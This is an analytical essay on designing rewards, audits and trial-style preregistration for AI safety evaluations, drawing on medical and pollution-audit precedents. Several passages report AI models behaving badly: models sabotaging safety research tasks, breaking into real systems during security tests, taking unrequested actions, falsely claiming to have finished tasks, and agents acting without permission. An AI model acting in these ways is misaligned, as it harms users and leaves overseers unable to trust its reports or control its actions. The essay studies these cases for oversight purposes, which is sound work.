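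Arena now ranks models on safety too. Its new alignment leaderboard assesses whether they take actions users didn't request, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), by the Chinese technology site IT之家. If companies can also test privately for this leaderboard, they can choose their best safety score in the same way. Much more money now depends on Arena's measurements. Its paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue in June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

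### What system cards leave out

System cards contain far more detail than a leaderboard, but the developer still chooses what goes into them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were chosen because they were unusually detailed.

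OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for its best-documented test. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's at most 5 of 19. Every report failed the same seven criteria. For example, none included a sample question from the tests, full details of how the company had tried to draw out the model's abilities, or a specific result that would have proved its conclusions wrong. If a company doesn't specify such a result beforehand, it can decide what a score means after seeing it.

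Two of the omissions could have changed how a reader judged the danger. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of practical virology, so o3 appeared no more capable than o1. But OpenAI had used an easier version, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers asked both models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The makers published their recommended method after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI may not have meant to hide the difference. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Google models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the rest.

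A reader also needs to know which version of a model the company tested. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that companies rarely test a model both with and without its safeguards. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests with safeguards on, a reader still doesn't know what it could do for someone who got around them. A test without safeguards would show that, but it wouldn't show how well the safeguards work.

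Reports by outside evaluators have similar gaps. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside organisations from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (thorough). The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for explaining how much access, time and computing power they had. An evaluator that found no dangerous behaviour in a week might have found some in a month, so readers can't judge the result without knowing the time limit.

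Companies can also make a bad result easy to miss when they report it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a Norwegian research centre's review, which compared the system card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The UK AI Security Institute had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this finding in the card, along with declines in resistance to malicious instructions and in the handling of self-harm, but placed these results under a reassuring headline. The reviewers considered this the clearest case of Anthropic presenting the model as better than the evidence showed.

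The reviewers also criticised Anthropic for no longer disclosing certain details about test questions in its training data, and noted that outsiders could not reproduce several of its strongest benchmark results. They found similar problems at OpenAI and Google, but judged that Anthropic still disclosed more than either about such contamination and about how its models compared with competitors'. A payer who penalised only the omissions that reviewers could find might therefore give the largest penalties to the companies that publish the most.

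Sometimes developers publish a model's card late or not at all. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, published a short card in April, and on June 27 released the report that Reed and colleagues examined. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. During a delay, outsiders can't tell whether the company has bad results, hasn't finished the tests or is slow at writing. California's law now requires the largest developers to publish a summary when they release a new frontier model, but the summary can leave out tests that outsiders don't know about.

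### What medicine gained from registering trials

Drug companies have long had the same opportunity to publish selectively. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) measured the effect using the US Food and Drug Administration's records of all 74 trials that companies had registered with it for 12 antidepressants. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the agency considered only 51% positive.

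In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been publicly registered before enrolling their first patient. When registering a trial, researchers have to state which outcome they will use to judge the treatment. Since 2007, US law has also required the results of many trials to be posted on a public register, usually within a year of the trial finishing.

Some evidence suggests that registration makes a large difference. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large, publicly funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers did not register their main outcome in advance, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 later trials, which researchers had registered, only 2 did. Registration may not fully explain the drop, because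 researchers may already have found the easiest treatments to discover.

Researchers don't always report the outcomes they registered, though. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading journals against their registered plans. Only nine had reported their outcomes correctly. In total, researchers had left out 354 registered outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so.

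Many sponsors also missed the legal deadline for posting results. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of 4,209 trials, and had posted them at all for 64%. The government could have fined sponsors who missed the deadline but had not done so. Because the trials were registered, outsiders could count the missing results, which they could not have done for a company's unregistered experiments.

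### A register for AI safety tests

*Safety Under Scaffolding* calls advance registration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for describing AI tests, has a field for whether a test's makers registered its design before building it. That field was empty for all 635 benchmarks the project examined, according to *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding proposal for a registration tool.

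Several papers propose what to register. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) offers a protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that testers register the types of harm they will look for, how rare a failure the test could detect, how they will choose cases and what result would affect the release decision. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) adds a useful question for reviewers: how many configurations did the researchers try?

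For an incentive scheme, an independent body could keep the register. The developer would make an entry before any test that could affect a payment, a permit or a public safety claim:

| | Registered before the test | Published afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, instructions, tools and safeguards | Any changes, with reasons |
| Variants | How many the developer will test | The score of every variant, including unreleased ones |
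| Tasks and scoring | Source and number of tasks, main measure and scoring method | The main measure first, then all the others |
| Runs | Number of runs and the rule for stopping | Every run, including those that crashed or that staff abandoned |
| Decision | The result that would delay or prevent release | Whether that result occurred and what the developer did |

The stopping rule would prevent developers from testing a model until it passes. A developer could still register up to five attempts and stop at the first pass, but it would have to publish the failures too. A payer who saw four failures followed by a pass would not treat the model as safe. If the developer decided on a sixth attempt after seeing the results, it would have to register that as a new test.

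When a result is missing, the developer should give a reason that an outsider can check, such as a cancelled product or a fault in the test. After a fixed deadline, the register would mark the result as overdue and the payer would count it as a failure. This would restore the premise Dye removed from Milgrom's argument, because the payer would know that a result was due and could interpret silence accordingly. It would also avoid the main weakness of the medical registers, where late sponsors usually faced no consequences. Software could flag overdue entries and unregistered measures, so nobody would have to check the reports by hand as Goldacre and colleagues did.

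Developers could try to get around the register by running a test secretly and registering it only once they knew the model would pass. The outside tester can prevent this by supplying new tasks for the registered test. Practising on other tasks will then help only if it really improves the model, because a lucky score in practice won't carry over to the new tasks.

Outside researchers can also register an experiment before the model they will test is released. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) proposes that they list eligible models when they register, then run the experiment on the first one that comes out afterwards. Because they don't have access to the model when they register, they can't keep adjusting their instructions until it gives the answer they want.

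### Cost, secrecy and hazardous detail

Registration takes time, and *Reproducibility* (2025) cites a survey in which researchers associated it with more stress and longer projects, although they recommended it overall. The burden could be much worse for an AI developer that runs thousands of tests while training a model. Registering all of them would be pointless, so the rule could cover only the tests the developer wants to use as evidence, plus any repeats of those tests on the same model or its variants. The software that runs the tests could fill in most of each entry.

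A strict plan could also discourage testers from following up on surprises. OpenAI found some failures in its long-running model only after staff had started using it, and no test registered in advance would have covered them. Developers should be free to report anything they find outside the plan, as long as they label it as unplanned. A payer should never penalise a developer merely because a warning it reported fell outside the plan.

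Secrecy is a more serious problem, because competitors could learn from a public entry that a new model was coming and what it could do. The developer can publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan, as suggested earlier for logs of agent runs, and reveal the plan itself when it releases the model. But it could then file 27 sealed plans with different targets and open only the one that its model met. The register should show how many sealed plans each developer has filed, and open every plan after a fixed period, even if the developer never releases the model.

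Some tests are too dangerous to publish in full. A question about making a virus more infectious might help someone do it, and even a list of the steps where a model failed could help an attacker. STREAM allows for this. If a developer leaves out sensitive details, Reed and colleagues count the criterion as met when a third party has confirmed them. The developer can usually still publish the number of tasks, the score and a comparison with human experts, perhaps with one partly redacted question. Bowen and colleagues would also require companies to give approved government bodies their results with and without safeguards.

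A developer could misuse this exception by calling an embarrassing result hazardous. The outsider who checks the withheld material should therefore see all of it, including the abandoned runs, and state publicly whether any of it contradicts the developer's conclusion. A statement as short as "two of the nine withheld results exceeded the registered limit" would be enough, and it would not help anyone make a weapon.

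## Choosing auditors and looking for signs of manipulation

The safeguards described so far all need an outsider to draw the sample, keep the test dates secret or read the results that a developer withholds. If the developer chooses and pays that outsider, and can replace them the next year, the outsider has a reason to be lenient. The six companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026.

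### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that a different arrangement can work is a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, factories likely to pollute heavily had needed an annual audit. Each factory hired and paid its own audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent its readings to the regulator.

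The system had strong formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories reported paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

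The experiment covered 473 factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. They also sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, they based auditors' pay on how closely the two sets of readings agreed, using this measure for each pollutant:

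**error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of repeat readings**

If an auditor reports 90 units of a pollutant and the repeat reading is 130, with a standard deviation of 80, the error is −0.5 standard deviations. One such gap proves little, because a factory's emissions change from week to week. But honest errors go in both directions and tend to cancel out over many readings, unlike those of an auditor who always reports low. The researchers paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

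Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely put a reading below the legal limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from hiring more honest auditors.

Pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new system about six months after the last audits, and the dirtiest factories had improved the most. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit, so those factories had the most to lose from an accurate report. Where nobody acts on bad results, better auditing might not reduce pollution at all.

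The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, but they argue that each would be weaker alone. A well-paid auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor whose readings were repeated would still want a reputation for leniency if factories hired their own auditors. The new system also left gaps. About 30% of the factories in each group submitted no audit, and auditors still arranged their visits in advance, which gave factories time to clean up for the day.

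An AI regulator could copy most of this. Developers would pay into a fund, the regulator would assign auditors from an approved pool, and a second team would repeat a fifth of the tests. The main difficulty is that very few organisations can test a leading AI model, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only three auditors are qualified, each will know that it will keep auditing the same developers. Random assignment then gives less protection, and the repeat tests matter more.

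### The dispute over private certifiers

Several recent laws and bills would instead rely on private certifiers, often called independent verification organisations. The government would set the safety outcomes and license these organisations to check whether developers achieve them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the main versions and argues against letting developers choose and pay their certifiers.

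Supporters include Gillian Hadfield, who developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball, the policy analyst who defended California's light regulation. They argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies building it, and that technical rules written by legislators will soon be out of date. Private certifiers, they say, are closer to the technology and would compete to develop better tests.

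Whether competition helps depends on what the certifiers compete over. A developer that wants to find its own faults might choose the most rigorous certifier, but one that mainly wants a certificate will prefer a certifier that is cheap, quick and rarely fails anyone. Gujarat's factories could also choose among licensed auditors, and competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing the work.

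Legislators have gone ahead in several places:

| Where | What the law or bill does | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed certifiers, who would report to federal overseers | Introduced in the House in July |
| California | SB 813 would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits | Failed |
| Connecticut | A pilot lets the state approve up to five certifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it | Enacted |
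| Virginia | A state commission will study the idea | Under study |

Anthropic also drafted a bill, which leaked. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it resembled the FRONTIER Act but had some tougher provisions and some milder ones, and that it would have overridden a good deal of state law.

Legal protection makes the conflict of interest worse, because a certificate that can defeat a lawsuit is worth far more to a developer than the certifier's fee. The threat of losing a licence deters certifiers from being lenient only if the government can tell which ones are. Gujarat's regulator could also strike off dishonest auditors, but before the experiment it had no repeat readings to identify them. A certification law therefore needs a budget for repeating some of the certifiers' tests.

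AI Frontiers would rather make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay the claims, so it has more reason to look carefully than a certifier, who would lose only a client. But developers would still choose their insurers, and an insurer that charged too little to cover a rare disaster could profit for years before one happened. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion also has no financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion accident from a $100 billion one.

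### Why paying auditors to catch violations can fail

A government might try to make auditors stricter by paying them for each violation they catch. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how this can undermine auditing. In the model, each auditor decides whether to invest in good tools. Auditors with good tools catch some of the unsafe companies, and the others catch none. Companies can see which kind of auditor they have before they decide how safe to be, but the government cannot tell the two kinds apart.

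Suppose that, without government money, a good auditor loses 1 unit on each company and a poor auditor breaks even. The government pays 3 units for each unsafe company an auditor catches, and a good auditor catches 60% of them. If companies were unsafe whoever audited them, good auditing would earn 0.6 × 3 − 1, or 0.8 units per company, and auditors would invest in it. But some companies behave safely when they see they have a good auditor. The auditor then has nothing to catch and loses 1 unit, even though its presence made the company safe. Auditors therefore stop investing in good auditing, which leaves these companies unsafe.

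Bova et al. recommend that the government pay every auditor except those it finds to have missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. The table compares the payment rules when companies adapt to their auditor. The last row is for the case where the government later discovers half of the violations that poor auditors miss.

| Payment rule | Good auditor earns | Poor auditor earns |
|---|---|---|
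| 3 units to everyone | 2 | 3 |
| 3 units for each violation caught | −1 | 0 |
| 3 units unless the government discovers a missed violation | 2 | 1.5 |

Only the last rule makes good auditing the better business. In this example it works as long as:

**share of missed violations discovered > extra cost of good auditing / payment**

With a cost of 1 and a payment of 3, the government has to discover more than a third of the missed violations, but only a tenth if the payment is 10. It still cannot leave everything to the auditors. Bova et al. say their scheme needs a government with a strong capacity to monitor the AI market.

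The incentives did less good when Bova et al. concentrated the market around 10 of the model's 50 AI companies. This is discouraging because the most advanced AI comes from about that many companies or fewer. They also found that stricter auditing can slow companies down when the risks are low. Whatever the model's details, an auditor who earns money only from violations earns nothing from a company that behaves well. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat avoided this problem because an auditor could earn it by correctly reporting that a factory was clean.

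### What auditors need to see

Even well-paid auditors will miss whatever the developer doesn't let them see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting auditors interview staff and examine the inner workings of models, the training process, and the company's records of its safety decisions and how it divides its computing power. The audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, since a model can do harm before release.

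The more confidence an audit is supposed to give, the more access the auditor needs. The paper defines four levels of audit. The first is roughly the best that auditors do today, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for all developers of advanced AI. It recommends that the leading companies soon move to the second, where auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to audit at the third or fourth level.

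Developers have legitimate secrets to protect, so Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking the company's, and their conclusions would lapse once the model had changed enough to invalidate them.

To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction, and a body that can remove an auditor's accreditation. It doesn't specify who should pay auditors, but calls for urgent exploration of alternatives to payment by the company under audit. Several of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they know the practical problems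 well but may also benefit from more demand for audits.

An auditor's request for access can help uncover problems before the auditor has read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company initially missed one of the four cases in which its models broke into real systems. It had found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found others with internet access that the first search had left out, and these contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. This wider search is reassuring about the omitted transcripts but less so about how transcripts were judged, because Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to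 review the 9.2 million that the search's first stage had flagged.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports is the most detailed recent example of an outside check on a developer's safety claims. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from and described their review as "relatively lightweight".

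Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

This distinction matters because paying for a verdict of "low risk" would reward a company whose models happened to be too weak to do much damage, and the verdict could become wrong as soon as a stronger model arrived. A payer who wants to reward safety work needs the auditor to say how much of the low risk is due to that work.

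The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring, one of the safeguards a payer would most want to know about, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples did not change their overall verdict.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments. A veto right is still a flaw in an audit, because if developers block the harshest reviews, the public sees only the milder ones.

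METR (2026) had reached a similar position in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought had too few respondents and too coarse a choice of answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one, a small example of the problem with missing results at Southern Water. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

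METR got much more access for its next assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

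This time, readers could check less of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to say that the redactions mattered, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

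People disagree about how far to trust METR. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. METR has about 35 employees. It takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money, and acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at those companies. Most importantly for an incentive scheme, Anthropic can end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

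METR's criticisms of Anthropic are a reason to doubt that METR is too friendly an evaluator. But it accepted Anthropic's main conclusion about risk in each of these reviews, which we would expect if the conclusion was right, but also if METR was a little too friendly. Outsiders need the evidence to tell the difference. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, makes this argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can judge the evaluators, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. The November redactions show that a developer can easily limit this transparency, even when the evaluator wants to publish.

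### Results bunched just inside a limit

No auditor can examine everything, so a payer also needs ways to spot suspicious reports. One warning sign is an unusual number of results just inside a limit. In Gujarat, many of the false readings under the old system were just below the legal standard. Duflo and colleagues suggest that readings far below the standard would have been more likely to attract the regulator's attention.

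To see how a payer could test for this, suppose a regulator penalises any AI product with 10 or more reported incidents per 1,000 runs. Over several years it has collected 252 reports with rates between 6 and 13:

| Incidents per 1,000 runs | 6–7 | 7–8 | 8–9 | 9–10 | 10–11 | 11–12 | 12–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 48 | 44 | 40 | 52 | 16 | 28 | 24 |
| Reports expected | 48 | 44 | 40 | 36 | 32 | 28 | 24 |

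Away from the limit, the number of reports falls by four with each step. If that trend continued across the limit, there would be 36 reports just inside it and 32 just outside. In fact there are 52 and 16, as if 16 reports had moved from just outside the limit to just inside it.

The regulator can check whether this might be luck. The two groups next to the limit contain 68 reports, and if the trend held, about 53% of them would be inside the limit. The standard deviation of the number inside is √(68 × 0.53 × 0.47), or about 4.1. An excess of 16 is almost four times that, and would occur by chance less than one time in 10,000.

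The regulator now has good evidence that companies were responding to the limit, but not that anyone misreported. The table would look exactly the same if sixteen companies had fixed just enough faults to get from 10.5 incidents to 9.5 and then stopped, as the scheme encouraged them to. The test also can't show which companies misreported, if any did, because about 36 of the 52 reports just inside the limit would have been there anyway. The regulator could have an outsider repeat the measurements for all 52. Some honestly reported products this close to the limit will exceed it on a second measurement, so the regulator should look for results that are much worse than the reported ones.

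A smooth pattern of results doesn't prove honesty either. A company that falsifies its figures can choose a number well inside the limit. And where the reward rises gradually, the results may have no obvious place to bunch. Between 67% and 72%, Edison earned more for every extra fraction of a point, so its staff had no particular score to stop at.

The test also needs many reports. A single score, such as xAI's 49% against its own limit of 50%, can't show a pattern, even if it may look suspicious. A developer that files four reports a year would take decades to produce enough. The method will be more useful where a payer receives figures for many products, customers or teams.

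### Edison's growing pile of invalid records

The number of cases a firm excludes can be a warning too. Maritz, the company that surveyed Edison's customers, rejected records with unusable phone numbers, and Edison's planners exploited this to keep unhappy customers out of the survey. Over four years, the number of planning records that Maritz classified as invalid more than tripled. Edison later went through them and set aside those that it thought had an innocent explanation, in an analysis that the California Public Utilities Commission reproduced:

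| Year | Invalid records | Explained by Edison | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 11,025 | 7,933 | 3,092 (28%) |
| 2001 | 15,076 | 10,258 | 4,818 (32%) |
| 2002 | 27,330 | 19,636 | 7,694 (28%) |
| 2003 | 34,767 | 32,159 | 2,608 (8%) |

Some of the explanations were clearly reasonable. For instance, Edison had ordered some of the jobs itself, so there was no customer to survey. In other records, the main phone field was empty but another field held a number that looked valid. The number of unexplained records fell by two thirds in 2003 while the total kept rising, so someone who looked only at the total would have thought the problem was getting worse that year.

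But the innocent causes Edison gave for the invalid records also included toll-free numbers and missing contact details. Planners had used both methods on purpose, and the CPUC found that managers had told them to. A blank field looks the same whether a planner forgot to fill it in or wanted to avoid a complaint. Edison replied that blanks were a small part of the total and often had legitimate causes. The CPUC called Edison's explanation of the invalid records "not persuasive".

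Even the unexplained records could have changed the score. In 2002, there were 7,694 of them, while Edison sent Maritz 83,791 job records. Removing about 4,190 unhappy customers from a list of that size would have lifted the planning score from the target to just above the dead band. Nobody knows how many of the 7,694 customers were unhappy, so this doesn't prove that the exclusions changed the score, but 28% was too much to leave unexplained.

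The payer could have settled much of this at the time by calling some of the excluded customers, since Edison had other contact details for many of them. Suppose 65% of surveyed customers gave a top score, but only 45% of the 200 excluded customers the payer reached did so. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 7 points, so a 20-point gap would show that the exclusions were raising the score. It wouldn't show who had intended that, but the payer wouldn't need to know this to decide whether to trust the score.

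Edison's first internal audit found only inadvertent problems. Its later investigation, which uncovered the deliberate manipulation, included interviews with nearly every current planner and a comprehensive analysis of its computer records. The vice president in charge of the planners told Edison's lawyers that every planner had surely "slipped a digit" at some point. Managers knew things that were not obvious from the records, and an auditor who checks only records can easily mistake a deliberate error for an accident. Auditors of AI developers should therefore interview the engineers who label and exclude runs, as well as read the logs.

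### Scores that stay steady when conditions get worse

The CPUC's staff thought Edison's managers should have been suspicious when customer satisfaction held up despite the shortage of planners and California's energy crisis. Edison pointed to the low scores at its overworked offices. The two sides were partly discussing different things, since a company's average can stay level while scores vary widely between its offices. They were also arguing after the event, when each could choose the comparison that suited it.

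A payer can estimate beforehand how many incidents a developer should report. Suppose an AI developer reports 40 incidents in a million agent runs. The next quarter it has three million runs, and its agents have broader permissions. If nothing else changed, the payer should expect at least 120 incidents. If the developer reports 40 again, either its agents now cause about a third as many incidents per run, or it is noticing or disclosing a smaller share of them.

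A real improvement usually leaves evidence that an auditor can check. If the developer says that a new safeguard prevented the other 80 incidents, its logs should contain something like 80 blocked attempts. If the model has stopped making the attempts, an outsider should see the same improvement in a random sample of runs. A developer that can show neither should be near the top of the list for an audit, although it hasn't necessarily misreported anything.

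### Disagreement with an independent measure

The most informative sign of manipulation is a gap between the firm's figure and someone else's measurement of the same thing. In Gujarat, the repeat readings showed that 29% of audits were false, whereas the auditors' reports alone could only have raised suspicions.

Two measures can also disagree without any misreporting. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on Anthropic's version of an index of AI capabilities. When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestion that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

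A payer can often find out why a developer's figure for a safety metric differs from an outsider's. Suppose a developer reports that its agents act without permission in 0.5% of runs. An outsider reads 2,000 random runs and finds 30 such cases, or 1.5%. If the developer's figure were right, the outsider would expect about 10 cases and would almost never find 30.

The outsider and the developer may be counting different things. The outsider might include attempts that a safeguard blocked, while the developer counts only those that succeeded. To check, both can score the same 200 runs, including all 30 disputed cases, without seeing each other's answers. If the developer's reviewers find only 10 of the 30, either the two sides disagree about what counts as an incident or the reviewers are missing some. If they find all 30, they can recognise these incidents, and the auditor should ask which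 runs the developer left out of its count.

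## Setting rewards, penalties and protection for people who report problems

Even if an auditor discovers that a developer left incidents out of its count, the developer will do it again next year if it still benefits on average. Its average gain depends on the size of the reward, the penalty if it is caught and the chance of being caught. That chance often depends on whether an employee is willing to speak up.

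### How strong the reward should be

Suppose a payer gives a developer b dollars for each point on a safety score, and overstating the score by m points costs the developer (c/2)m². The cost rises faster than the overstatement because a small exaggeration may need only a generous reading of a few cases, while a large one needs false records and more people to keep quiet. The developer keeps exaggerating until one more point would cost as much as it earns:

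**overstatement = b / c**

If b is $2 million and c is $1 million, the developer overstates its score by 2 points, which earns it $4 million and costs it $2 million. If the payer doubles the reward to $4 million a point, the developer overstates its score by 4 points and collects $16 million for points it didn't earn.

A stronger reward also produces more real safety. If improving the true score by e points costs the developer (k/2)e², the developer will improve it by b/k points, which also doubles when b doubles. But the ratio of real improvement to exaggeration stays at c/k whatever the reward. The payer can raise that ratio only by making exaggeration more expensive, for instance through audits, or by making safety work cheaper.

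Some developers can exaggerate more easily than others, so a high score may come from a safe developer or from one that is good at exaggerating. If they all exaggerated by the same amount, the payer could subtract it. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study decisions where the data become less informative the more the decision depends on them. They argue that the decision maker should commit in advance to putting less weight on such data.

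A small example shows why. Suppose the payer wants each payment to match the developer's true safety, and developers vary as much in how easily they exaggerate (1/c) as in how safe they are, with no link between the two. If each reported point changes the payment by b, where 1 would be a full point's worth, the average squared error in the payments is proportional to:

**(1 − b)² + b⁴**

| Weight on reported scores (b) | Error from ignoring real differences | Error from rewarding exaggeration | Total |
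|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A payer who keeps adjusting the weight to match the reliability of the latest reports will settle at 0.68. Frankel and Kartik call this a fixed point in *Improving Information*, a set of slides on the same work, and find that the best rule is flatter, as it is here. At 0.59, developers exaggerate less, so their reports become reliable enough to justify a weight of 0.74. The payer has to keep the weight at 0.59 anyway, because developers would respond to a higher one by exaggerating more. A contract that fixes the weight for several years would help.

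Paying a lump sum for reaching a target can encourage more faking than a gradual reward. With the same c of $1 million, a $10 million prize makes it worthwhile to fake up to about 4.5 points, since (1/2) × 4.5² is roughly 10. A developer that is 4 points short will therefore fake all 4, whereas a gradual reward of $2 million a point would have led it to fake only 2. However, a gradual reward leads every developer to exaggerate a little. Some decisions, such as whether to allow a release, have to be yes or no, and for those the payer most needs a measurement that the developer can't influence.

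### How likely detection has to be

Suppose misreporting would bring a firm an extra gain G. If the payer catches it, the firm has to repay G and pay a further fine F. With a probability p of being caught, the firm can expect to make (1 − p)G − pF. Honesty therefore pays when:

**p ≥ G / (G + F)**

If the only penalty is repayment, F is zero and p has to be 100% to deter gaming, because a firm that is caught only returns the money and loses nothing by trying.

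Southern California Edison had to refund $80.7 million: $28 million in rewards for customer satisfaction, $20 million in rewards for employee safety, and $32.7 million that customers had contributed to staff bonuses. The California Public Utilities Commission added a $30 million fine, which it expected to deter Edison and other utilities. Southern Water had to pay £91.2 million for the penalties it had avoided. Ofwat's original figure of £75 million had risen to £80 million by the time of the settlement, probably because of inflation, and the delay added £11.2 million. Ofwat considered a further penalty of £37.7 million appropriate, but only £3 million of it went to the Treasury. Nearly all the rest went to customers as lower bills.

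| | Gain | Fine | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edison, with the fine it proposed | $80.7 million | $2.5 million | 97% |
| Edison, actual fine | $80.7 million | $30 million | 73% |
| Edison, highest fine that regulatory staff proposed | $80.7 million | $102.2 million | 44% |
| Southern Water, actual penalty | £91.2 million | £37.7 million | 71% |
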